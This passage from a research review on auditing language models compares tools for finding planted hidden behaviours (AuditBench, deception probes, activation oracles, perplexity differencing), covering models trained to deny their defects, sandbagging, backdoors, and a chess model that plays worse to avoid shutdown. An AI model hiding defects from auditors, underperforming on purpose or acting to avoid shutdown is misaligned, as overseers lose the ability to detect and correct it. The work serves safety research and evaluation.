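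The overall success rates also average over all 56 models, including the 12 used for tuning, but the resulting inflation should be small. If tuning had inflated a tool's success on those 12 by 20 points and nowhere else, its overall rate would be about 4 points too high. The team also chose its settings using the quick checks rather than the agent's final success. This probably limits the inflation further, since tools that did well on the checks often failed to help the agent.

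### Results by training recipe

How a model learned its defect strongly affects whether an audit succeeds. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeds on 51.3% of audits of document-trained SFT models, the easiest group, and 22.2% of audits of transcript-trained KTO models, the hardest. Both groups cover the same 14 behaviours.

The ranking of tools also changes with the training method. On document-trained SFT models, the five white-box tools average 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for the default agent. On transcript-trained SFT models, the averages are nearly the same, at 34.4% for the white-box tools and 33.5% for the default agent. On KTO models, the white-box tools do worse than chat alone, by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on transcript-trained ones. Over all 56 models, the gains and losses cancel almost exactly. A paper would have reported that white-box tools help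 if it had used only the document-trained SFT models, or that they do harm if it had used only KTO models.

The best black-box tool's performance also depends on the training recipe. The tool has the model continue many pieces of raw text outside the chat format, and reaches 86.6% on document-trained SFT models and 82.6% on document-trained KTO models. These models learned their behaviour from documents, so it makes sense that they reveal it when asked to write documents. The gain is modest on transcript-trained models and largely disappears on those trained with KTO, where nine of the 12 tools score below the default agent and none beats it by more than 2.1 points.

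The gap is even wider for a white-box method from outside the AuditBench team. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, breaks each matrix of differences into components, and keeps only the strongest. The hope is that the strongest component holds the defect and the weaker ones hold the training against confession. It then asks the altered model 15 questions and has GPT-5 make ten guesses at the defect from the answers. This works on 85–98% of document-trained models and 18–38% of transcript-trained ones.

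The researchers got the idea by looking at weight differences in AuditBench's own models, each of which has exactly one planted behaviour. So they also tried it on a model from outside the benchmark, the kind described earlier that exploits 52 biases of reward models. GPT-5 identified none of the biases with one component per matrix, and three out of a possible ten with two or three components. The researchers call this experiment brief and preliminary, but it showed more about which part of the method was specific to AuditBench than another run on the benchmark could have.

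### Fitted to SFT, or harder under KTO?

AuditBench tuned its white-box tools on SFT models. The tools helped on SFT models but not on KTO models, as would happen if they were overfit to the development set. But KTO also suppresses confession more strongly than SFT does, so the tools might have failed on KTO models with any settings.

The published averages are partial evidence that the white-box tools do worse on KTO models not only because those models are harder to audit in general. The default agent succeeds on 35.5% of audits overall and on 40.2% and 33.5% in the two SFT groups, which implies an average of about 34% on KTO models. That is less than 3 points below its SFT average, while the white-box tools' average falls by about 10 points, from 41% on SFT models to 31% on KTO models.

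The tools average 22.2% on transcript-trained KTO models, and the default agent does slightly better than most of them, so its score is probably around 25%. That would put it at about 43% on document-trained KTO models, no worse than on the SFT ones. If so, KTO lowers every tool's score on transcript-trained models, but on document-trained models it lowers scores for the white-box tools and not for plain chat.

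Two explanations remain for the document-trained models. The settings may have been fitted to SFT, or KTO may remove the evidence these tools look for. The second is plausible because KTO directly penalises confessions, and some of the tools work by bringing out something close to a confession. For example, the more successful of the two steering vectors comes from prefilled confessions. A tool that returns only noise can also push the agent below its chat-only score by wasting its time. In AuditBench, the agent can read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor. Agents that read Petri's summaries question the target about a third as often as the default agent, and many chase ideas from Petri that have nothing to do with the planted defect.

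Several other results count against overfitting as the main cause. The tools with the longest sweeps, the sparse autoencoder and the logit lens, gave little benefit on any kind of model, including the kind used to tune them. The team also tuned honesty steering, but it scored 11 points below the default agent on document-trained SFT models. *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* tests a white-box method that puts activations into words, which the AuditBench team had no part in tuning. Its rate of strong evidence also drops under KTO, from 0.177 to 0.082. That test used the models from before the correction, so the size of the drop may not hold.

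By contrast, the method based on weight differences succeeds on at least 85% of document-trained models with either kind of training against confession. KTO evidently leaves the defect in the weights, where a white-box tool can find it. Unlike the other methods, though, the weight-difference method needs access to the base model, and its figures also predate the correction.

It seems more likely that KTO obscures the signals these tools use than that the chosen settings happened to suit SFT. The team could test this directly, with little extra work, by repeating the sweeps on the 12 KTO models that share the six development behaviours, then running both versions of each tool on KTO models with the other eight behaviours. If the version tuned on KTO models regained its lead over chat, the original settings were the problem. If neither version helped, KTO models are harder for these tools.

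### The six tuned behaviours against the other eight

KTO models are new only in their training method. To find out whether the tools were fitted to particular behaviours, we would look only at SFT models and compare the tools' success on the six behaviours used for tuning with their success on the eight others. Sheshadri and colleagues chart every tool's results on each model but do not report this comparison.

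The comparison should use each tool's lead over the default agent, because the six behaviours may be easier or harder to find than the eight. For example, the default agent finds the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 audits but deference in only 17 of 64. If the white-box tools led by 10 points on the tuned behaviours and had no lead on the others, that would suggest that tuning had inflated their scores. Equal leads would suggest that the tools generalise, at least to behaviours of similar types.

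The paper's two case studies give some evidence of inflation. In one, white-box tools help to find a development behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. On the document-trained SFT model, the default agent names this behaviour in 1 run of 16, compared with 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. In the other, none of the white-box tools helps to find an untouched behaviour, praising Anthropic researchers. However, two black-box tools reached 15 of 16 on the AI-regulation model, so its behaviour may just be easy to find once an auditor has any hint of where to look.

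Two behaviours cannot settle the question, and even all 14 would leave a lot of doubt. Tools suit some behaviours much better than others. With Petri's transcripts, the agent gains 24 successes out of 64 on deference and loses 23 on animal welfare. If a tool's lead over chat varies between behaviours with a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between its average lead on the six and on the eight would have a standard error of about 11 points. The comparison would reveal severe inflation but miss moderate inflation. It would still be worth publishing because it needs no new audits.

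### A split for a team with 14 behaviours

A team might want to use AuditBench's 56 models to show that a new auditing tool finds types of defect that weren't used to develop it. The team should write down how it groups behaviours into types before seeing the results, because otherwise it could choose the grouping that makes the tool look best. It should also keep every model with a held-out behaviour out of development. If the flattery model trained on documents is in the development set, the flattery model trained on transcripts no longer tests a new behaviour.

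With the three types above, one reasonable split is this:

| Part | Behaviours | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Development set | Three that please the user and three that slant advice | The 12 SFT models |
| Test of new training against confession | The same six | The 12 KTO models |
| Test of new behaviours | The other two of each of those types | All 16 |
| Test of a new type | The four that spoil the model's work | All 16 |

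The team keeps one whole type of behaviour out of tuning, which AuditBench's own split does not do. It draws the development behaviours at random within each remaining type, tunes the tool, and then runs the finished version and the default agent once on everything else. This narrows the development set, which may produce a worse tool. Variety within the remaining types can help, as it did when Anthropic's AI agents tuned their methods on several benchmarks at once.

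The main weakness of this split is that it tests a new type of defect on only four behaviours. If the tool finds half of all such defects, the standard error of its measured detection rate is 25 percentage points. Even a drop from 60% on the six development behaviours to 20% on the four new ones would be less than one and a half standard errors of the difference, counting each behaviour as either found or missed.

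Leaving out one type at a time makes better use of the same models. The team tunes the tool on two types and tests it on the third, then repeats this from scratch until each type has been left out once. All 14 behaviours contribute a result, each from a version of the tool that wasn't tuned on that behaviour's type. Tuning takes three times as much work, but the final test still takes 896 audits, as many as an ordinary one, because only one version audits each model.

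Here are some invented results, with the ordinary score on the development behaviours for comparison:

| Type | Behaviours | Chat alone | Tool tuned on all three types | Tool tuned without this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleases the user | 5 | 55% | 70% | 66% |
| Slants its advice | 5 | 30% | 60% | 52% |
| Spoils its work | 4 | 15% | 50% | 20% |
| All behaviours | 14 | 35% | 61% | 48% |

The team would normally report 61%. For a new type of defect, 48% is the better estimate, but it obscures how little the tool improves on chat for spoiled work. Without tuning on that type, it finds only 5 percentage points more of it than chat does. The team should report all three types separately, because the next new type might resemble the worst of them. Three types are also a very small sample, so the tool could easily score below 20% on a fourth.

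Holding out one behaviour at a time would take 14 rounds instead of three and would be a less strict test than holding out a broader type. When flattery is held out alone, emotional attachment and deference remain in the development set, and a filter that suits those will probably suit flattery. Behaviours can also be grouped by when they appear. Flattery, emotional attachment and self-promotion show up in ordinary replies, whereas the coded messages appear only when the model believes it is writing synthetic data. The weight-difference method did well on overt behaviours such as deference and badly on context-dependent ones such as the coded messages and the rigged reward functions. A team whose tool might share that weakness should also try tuning on the overt behaviours and testing on the context-dependent ones.

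The method works only if each round starts from scratch, with layers, filters and prompts chosen again. Developers remember earlier rounds, so the safest approach is to tune by a fixed procedure, such as a list of settings with a rule for choosing among them, or an AI agent that begins each round with no record of the others.

The team then has an estimate for the tuning procedure, not for any single tool. The version it releases will normally be tuned on all 14 behaviours, so no behaviour in the benchmark is new to that version. If the team dislikes the 48% and changes the procedure, the next estimate will also be partly a development score. The team therefore needs to keep at least one more type of defect aside until the end. The AuditBench team's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, auditing-agents, includes a Qwen model trained for research sandbagging, which is not among the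 14 behaviours. Using this model as a final test of a black-box tool takes almost no extra work, provided that nobody on the team has already tried the tool on it. A white-box tool built for Llama would need rebuilding first, and if it then failed, the team would not know whether the cause was the new base model or the new type of defect.

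## Testing trained detectors on kinds of deception they have not seen

Developers train some auditing tools directly on examples labelled as defective or clean, so the choice of examples largely determines what these tools can find. Most of the evidence comes from lie detectors for language models, which researchers have trained on one kind of lie and tested on others.

### How a deception probe is built

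The instruction-pair probe introduced earlier follows a recipe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025), an AI safety organisation. Both *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* and Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, describe it:

1. Collect contrasting examples. The model gets the start of a simple statement, such as "The blue whale is the", once after an honest instruction and once after a deceptive one.
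2. Record the activations at one layer. Each token gives a list $x$ of several thousand numbers.
3. Fit a direction. Logistic regression finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ for which the score $w \cdot x + b$ tends to be high after the deceptive instruction and low after the honest one.
4. Set a threshold. A reply's score is the average over its tokens, and the threshold is the value that only 1% of ordinary harmless replies exceed.

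The probe can easily learn something that merely accompanies lying in the training data. Suppose the activations contain two features. One is 1 when the model says something it believes to be false, and the other is 3 when it is playing a character. Both are otherwise 0. In the training data, the model lies whenever it plays a character and is honest otherwise, so the last two cases in this table never occur.

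| Reply | Lying | In character | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, as itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lie, in character | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Honest, in character | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Lie, as itself | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two features always appear together in training, so the training data does not show which one matters. Logistic regression typically weights each feature by how far it shifts between the two groups, so here the probe adds the first feature to three times the second. With a threshold of 5, it makes no mistakes on its training data. On cases outside that data, it flags every honest character and misses every lie the model tells as itself.

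The standard measure for such detectors is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The example probe has an AUROC of 1 on the first two cases and 0 on the last two.

Real probes make similar mistakes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found that the standard probe flags many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a model that was playing a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about the 737 MAX crashes. EleutherAI, a research group, tested five linear probes for a lie-detection contest. Each probe gave honest replies significantly higher deception scores than lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

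### Scores on kinds of lie left out of training

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on cases where a model was told to be dishonest about simple facts, then tested it on more elaborate kinds of deception that were missing from the training data. In one scenario, a model working as a stock trader uses an illegal tip and must then explain the trade to its boss. In another, it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports an AUROC above 0.96 on such tests, which is a very good result.

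The other headline result was that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each reply. With the threshold corrected, the share caught on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The mistake doesn't affect the AUROC of 0.96, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

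The same recipe did much worse on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets, with 0.518 on deliberate underperformance. Scores ranged from 0.374, on a dataset where the model's role pressures it to deny facts it knows, to 0.984, on one where the model is explicitly told to lie, as in the probe's training. Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

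The researchers then wrote instructions for specific kinds of deception, such as concealment or bluffing, and trained a probe on each. Picking the best of these probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The researchers used the test answers to pick them, so some of the gain is luck. The best probe on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half only 45% of the time. A single probe for all ten datasets, chosen on a small validation sample, averaged 0.721, which is the more relevant figure for an auditor who doesn't know what kind of deception to expect.

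A probe can score low on an unseen kind of deception even when the model's activations contain the information needed to detect it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-played deception. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on those kinds scored between 0.87 and 0.95, using only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. The role-play probe had combined those directions in a way that did not carry over to the other kinds.

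Yoo and Skapars found a better combination by using labelled examples of the target kind of deception to choose, on average, between 8 and 15 of the 100 directions. They still fitted the probe only to role-play. This raised the scores from 0.706 to 0.929 and from 0.606 to 0.832, but these figures are an upper limit because the target kinds served as development data. When a language model chose the directions from descriptions of what they encode, without seeing any target data, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662.

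More flexible detectors also do poorly on kinds of deception they were not trained on. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned whole language models to answer whether a transcript contained a lie. They drew lies from 12 settings. In one, a chess-playing model learns that it will be shut down if its rating gets too high, and picks a worse move. They trained Gemma 3 models on half the kinds of lie. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those kinds, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning.

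Combining more datasets did not help. A detector trained on false claims of being unable to handle text pictures did work on the chess games, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted success better than their own categories of lie did. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt. Testers should therefore run an untrained baseline on the unseen kinds of deception, since a trained detector may add nothing there.

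### Lies that come from training

Detectors that work when a prompt tells a model to lie may fail when the model has learned to lie in training. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of different kinds of lies, includes both prompted and trained lying. According to Cooney and colleagues, instruction-pair probes and classifiers based on follow-up questions performed near chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

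Anthropic's November 2025 comparison covered five settings in which models say things they believe to be false. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary from the education site DAIR.AI Academy, reports an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88 when a model judges its own statements in a separate conversation. General honesty training raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%. Asking a model to judge its own statements requires no labelled lies, so the method is not fitted to any particular kind of lie. However, it relies on the model's cooperation, which training against confession may remove.

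Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared prompted and trained lying. For prompted lies, they gave models various instructions to lie or be honest, then asked them trivia questions. For trained lies, they built 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Some underperform at mathematics in English, for example, or secretly assume that the user is a woman, and all 13 deny their behavior when asked about it.

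They tested the instruction-pair probe and two detectors that ask follow-up questions. The did-you-lie probe asks the model whether it lied and reads the activations at its yes-or-no answer. The other asks 50 unrelated questions and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no" answers. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so chance is again 0.5.

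| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the instruction-pair probe's problem is its threshold, which was set on ordinary chat and did not suit the new cases. If the scores of lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. The probe reached only 0.52 because of the threshold it used. A tester who reports only AUROC would miss this failure, and an auditor can't choose a better threshold without labelled examples of the new kind of deception.

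The trained lies differed from the trivia lies in subject as well as origin. To separate these effects, Cooney and colleagues prompted a Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned to lie to behave like the model organisms that assume the user's gender. The instruction-pair probe was at chance on these prompted lies too, so training was not the main reason it failed on the trained ones. The did-you-lie probe reached 0.85 on the prompted lies, so fine-tuning probably caused its failure on the trained ones.

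A fourth detector, a language model that reads the target's written reasoning, still reached 0.82 on the trained lies. But the researchers had kept only replies in which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief, and this gave the detector an advantage.

### Tools that put activations or behaviour into words

Some newer tools are trained on more general tasks than spotting lies. Karvonen and colleagues trained their activation oracles on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after a passage. The training activations all came from models without planted secrets, and the researchers then tested the oracles on secret-keeping models.

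One group of these models gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On models that follow a coded instruction and deny it, the margin was smaller, at 59% against 52%. Both tests involve unseen behaviour, because none of the three training tasks involved extracting a secret that a model had learned in fine-tuning.

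*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle might still succeed by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that. Karvonen and colleagues checked for this by fine-tuning models on biographies of 100 invented people, then giving the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a name. When asked about details such as the person's favourite food, oracles for open-weight models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training. An oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. The oracles therefore retrieve some knowledge that is not in the text, but not reliably.

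The oracles benefited from more varied training, unlike Hopkins and colleagues' lie detectors. The full mixture of tasks gave the best result in ten of 12 combinations of model and test. For one model, the researchers also added the word-prediction task while keeping the number of examples at 400,000, which improved most scores. Variety may have helped the oracles more because their tasks differ from one another much more than kinds of lie do.

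Introspection adapters are added weights that make a model report what it has learned. *Introspection Adapters* varied the number of behaviour categories used to train them for Qwen3 14B, and more categories helped only up to a point. Increasing the number from one to seven raised the rate of correct reports from 20.5% to 64.4% on new behaviours from the adapter's own training distribution. On AuditBench's models, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off.

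The choice of training categories mattered too. For Llama 3.3 70B, including a category of harmless role-play lowered the average rate of correct reports from 40.5% to 25.6% on the AuditBench models the researchers call misalignment-style. The researchers suggest that so many harmless examples taught the adapter not to report harmful behaviour.

According to a footnote, the researchers left two of the eight categories out of the main adapter's training because that combination gave the best overall results. For two deliberately underperforming models, they switched to an adapter trained on underperformance because it did better there. The outside models therefore seem to have served partly as a development set. This second adapter mentioned underperformance in 33.0% of its reports on the two models and in 15.8% of its reports on AuditBench models without that defect. Its training had included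 28 underperforming models, so the test covered new examples of a type it had already seen.

Nine models that obey harmful requests written in a cipher were a better test of an unseen type, because nothing in the adapter's training resembled them. A program condensed the adapter's reports into five guesses, and one of the five was right in 57.8% of runs. The reports mentioned that the models no longer refused harmful requests, but they never mentioned the cipher. On the model that exploits biases in reward models, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 biases but not the aim behind them. Adapters also tend to falsely report behaviours from their training set when a model has none of them, so a tester needs to count false reports on clean models.

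### Finding a signal the user does not suspect

In the secret-keeping tests, Karvonen and colleagues asked the oracle a direct question about the secret, which an auditor could do only after guessing that there was one. They asked an open question about models fine-tuned to give bad financial, medical or sports advice. With the oracle's help, an agent scored an average of 2 out of 5 on these models, the score for naming the subject of the fine-tuning without noticing that anything was wrong. Most of these models behaved normally outside their subject, so a higher score may not have been possible.

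Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much a user's prior knowledge matters in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers to rely on a signal that had nothing to do with the task. One signal was a hospital tag, which they put on the hand X-rays of all children before puberty so that the classifier could estimate age from it. The others were a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a classifier as defective if adding the signal changed its answer to the class linked to that signal more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

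The researchers then tried three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution highlights the parts of an image that influenced the classifier's answer, concept activation measures how much a concept named by the user affected it, and training-point ranking lists the training images that influenced it most. When the researchers knew the signal and gave the classifier images that contained it, attribution and concept activation could reveal the tag or the stripes but did less well on the blur. Attribution also raised false alarms about normal classifiers. When the images lacked the signal, none of the methods reliably distinguished defective classifiers from normal ones.

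In a second experiment, 200 people judged whether a dog breed classifier was fit to use. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. None of the explanations helped the uninformed group detect the problem. In the informed group, only concept activation helped, and only when the signals were visible.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods when the signal is unknown, and argues that some may be effective after all. That is a reason to retest particular methods, but Adebayo and colleagues' user study also measured whether people noticed the defect. Developers who demonstrate a tool on a defect they planted already know what to look for, like the informed group in that study. Testers should give the tool to people who don't know what the defect is, and include clean models so that they can't assume there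 is one.

### Whether anyone can label deception

Every lie detector's score depends on someone having correctly labelled which replies are lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack trustworthy examples of strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal.

One difficulty is distinguishing strategic deception, which depends on what someone else will believe, from behaviour learned simply because it worked. A model trained to misbehave after a trigger may be closer to the second. In 2024, Anthropic built probes from a generic question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. The probes detected backdoored behaviour across several base models and triggers. But they worked because the activations clearly differed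 between prompts that would set off the behaviour and prompts that would not, and Anthropic left open whether naturally deceptive models would be as easy to detect.

Role-play is another difficulty. MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, includes a prompt that casts the model as an agent hiding a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and voice, as if writing a story. Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, and then found it very hard to convince it otherwise. If Gemini sincerely believed it was Qwen, it was not lying when it said so.

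Liars' Bench counts any statement the model believes to be false as a lie, so it doesn't have to decide whether the model is being strategic. Smith and colleagues reply that this still requires knowing what the model believes. Fine-tuning a belief into the model doesn't remove that requirement, because someone still has to check that the model adopted the belief.

Cooney and colleagues tried to do that by looking for the belief in their organisms' written reasoning, then testing whether it influenced tasks unlike those in training. For instance, a model that secretly assumes the user is a woman should choose feminine forms when translating the user's words into French. Across such tasks, the organisms built on the newer Qwen model acted on the assumed gender 78% of the time. The researchers admit that the method is circular, because it can verify only lies that are detectable in at least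 some setting. The test set therefore cannot include a model that hides its beliefs everywhere.

Wrong labels also limit the score that any detector can reach. If a fraction $a$ of the supposed lies and a fraction $b$ of the supposedly honest replies are mislabelled, a perfect detector has an expected AUROC of

$$1-\frac{a+b}{2}.$$

In one Liars' Bench dataset, models give wrong answers to questions that could help someone build a weapon. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the labels, and it disagreed with 34% of those on lies and 13% of those on honest replies. If all these disagreements were labelling errors, a perfect detector would score only about 0.77. Some detectors that score poorly on unseen lies may therefore be better than they seem.

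Wrong labels can also inflate a detector's score on the kinds of deception it was trained on, because it can learn the labeller's mistakes. A high score on those kinds is therefore no evidence that the labels are right. Hopkins and colleagues changed about 25% of their labels after a second check, and 46% in a setting where models judge their own earlier statements.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses for a lie detector, which need different evidence. A tester who wants to make confident claims about what a model believes needs verified beliefs and far better scores than any detector in their study reached on trained lies. A detector could still be useful as one of several auditing tools, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general and not only to lies. For that use, the tester can label something observable, such as whether a trading model concealed the tip it used, and claim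 only that the detector finds that kind of concealment.

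## Checking that a tool finds the defect and not traces of planting

Planting a defect avoids most of the labelling problems of lie detection, because whoever trained the model organism knows what went into it. But a tool may find the defect only through traces of the training. A model trained on thousands of texts about one subject may be biased towards that subject even in unrelated conversations.

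### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found this leaning by comparing a model organism with the same model before fine-tuning. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through both. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activations at a middle layer from the organism's, then averaged the differences over all the samples.

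They turned these averages into words with the logit lens and with Patchscope, a related method that inserts a vector into a short prompt and records what the model predicts next. They also used the averages to steer the organism while it answered unrelated prompts, such as a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. A model fine-tuned on false facts about baking responded with cake instructions. A model that had picked up a preference for cats from training only on number sequences brought up cats.

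The team then had GPT-5, acting as an investigator agent, describe the fine-tuning of 33 model organisms. With the activation differences and five questions to each model, the agent got at least the broad subject right for 91% of them, compared with 39% using chat alone and 50 questions. Its descriptions earned one of the top two grades, which required specific details, for 30% of the organisms when it had the differences and 1% when it didn't.

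The trace stayed readable even when the researchers compared each model organism with the base model from before chat training, although that difference also includes the effects of that training. Chat training alone left little or nothing that the method could read. Fine-tuning on broader domains left weaker traces than those in the model organisms.

Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the trace. If every training text concerns baking, a model can reduce its training error by leaning towards baking in every context. To test this, they replaced the organism's activations along the direction of the trace with the original model's. All three models they tried became worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, and two became better at predicting unrelated text.

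Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace. Adding 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 documents about the defect clearly weakened it, and with 40,000 added, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the subject. But some models also learned the false facts less well, most noticeably Llama 3.2 1B. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that AuditBench's models are also narrow fine-tunes, and may be easier to audit than models whose defects emerged more diffusely.

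### Perplexity differencing

Some model organisms also reveal their defect in what they write when given almost no prompt. Perplexity differencing, a method from 2026, exploits this. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of $n$ tokens, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 5 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to pick from five equally likely tokens. The method has four steps:

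1. Take about 10,000 openings of three tokens each from general collections of web text or code.
2. Have the model organism continue each opening for up to 100 tokens, always choosing the likeliest next token. The opening can stand alone as raw text, or it can begin the model's reply to the message "Tell me anything."
3. Calculate the perplexity of each completion under the organism and under a reference model, usually the same model before fine-tuning.
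4. Rank the completions by the gap between the two, and read those that the organism finds likely and the reference model finds surprising.

In an invented example, a model secretly loyal to Russia continues one opening with a remark about mild weather in Lisbon and another with a complaint about sanctions. The weather remark has a perplexity of 2 under the organism and 2.3 under the reference model. The complaint has a perplexity of 2.5 under the organism and 20 under the reference model, a gap nearly 60 times as large. In a list of 10,000 completions sorted by this gap, the complaint will be among the first few an auditor sees.

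The method was tested on 76 model organisms with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. For the vast majority, the top 100 completions revealed the purpose of the fine-tuning. Backdoored models often produced their hidden response without the trigger, and when that response was a fixed sentence, it typically came first in the list. Models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training also showed misbehaviour that was absent from their training data, so the completions were not all memorised training text.

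On AuditBench, an investigator agent given the top-ranked completions found the defect in 73% of audits on average, more than it did with any of the benchmark's own tools. It succeeded on nearly all the document-trained models. Using an unrelated model from another family as the reference worked almost as well as using the original model.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a similar black-box method. At each token, it amplifies the difference between the fine-tuned model's scores for the possible next tokens and those of a reference model, so that suppressed words appear in the output. It did as well on AuditBench as the weight-difference method described earlier. Simple comparisons of activations, weights and output probabilities can therefore all expose many current model organisms.

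Perplexity differencing failed on some defects. On the UK AI Security Institute's deliberately underperforming models, it found no sign of the underperformance. In one case it revealed the overuse of double negatives, a harmless habit that the Institute had added to the model as a distraction. For the model that secretly assumes its user is a woman, none of the top 100 completions clearly showed that assumption. These failures make sense, because there is no particular reason to expect a model that answers certain test questions badly to mention it when continuing random text.

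The developers warn that benchmarks built from leaky organisms could give people false confidence in the wrong tools. A more capable model that was strategically deceptive would probably not reveal its aims in response to three random tokens. The developers therefore want organisms with supposedly hidden defects to resist their method, perplexity differencing. This requirement is sensible, but a benchmark that admits only resistant organisms can't fairly compare perplexity differencing with other tools, because it excludes the organisms on which the method succeeds.

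They also argue that the method is useful as a first check on models fine-tuned by someone else. If a company downloads a model that a third party has deliberately trained to favour a product, the traces of that training are real evidence, although finding no traces would not prove that the model is sound. The score of a tool that relies on traces is therefore relevant to auditing third-party fine-tunes, but much less relevant to finding defects that emerged across a developer's whole training process.

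### The same defect planted in seven ways

To measure how much the planting method matters, Szablewski and colleagues planted the same defects in different ways and kept the strength of the behaviour roughly equal. The latest version of their study covers 61 models, built on OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, with three harmless defects: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in conversations about the military.

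The most realistic of the seven recipes plants the defect during preference training rather than in a separate stage. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of replies which one to favour. OLMo's training data are public, so the researchers could rerun this training and introduce the defect by changing or adding less than 2.5% of the pairs. The other six recipes fine-tune a finished model on preference pairs, transcripts or synthetic documents, either alone or with an equal amount of unrelated data.

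The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until all models with the same defect showed it about equally often on relevant prompts. The defect appeared in an average of 0.14% of responses to unrelated prompts. The researchers also gave the models' ordinary output to an investigator that had no information about the defects. They excluded the document-trained submarine models from the main results because the investigator did too well on them.

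The table shows the results for the remaining OLMo submarine models. The last column is the share of probability that the logit lens gives to relevant words when applied to the last layer's activation differences.

| How the researchers planted the habit | Responses on military topics that mention submarines | Probability on relevant words |
|---|---|---|
| As part of ordinary preference training | 80.5% | 3.4% |
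| Separate preference training, with unrelated data | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| Separate preference training, alone | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts, with unrelated data | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts, alone | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The model in the first row shows the habit slightly more often than the one in the last row, but its signal is only a twentieth as strong. A developer who tested the logit lens only on the transcript-trained model would reach a very different conclusion from one who tested it on the model with the habit mixed into ordinary training.

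Across all three defects, the version planted during ordinary preference training had close to the lowest score with both activation oracles and steering. With the logit lens, the preference for Italian food was the one exception. The ranking of the other recipes changed with the defect and sometimes with the base model. For the submarine habit, scores also depended on whether the training examples were rewritten from existing data or wholly synthetic. The order of the training data made little difference, although the researchers checked this only for the cake beliefs.

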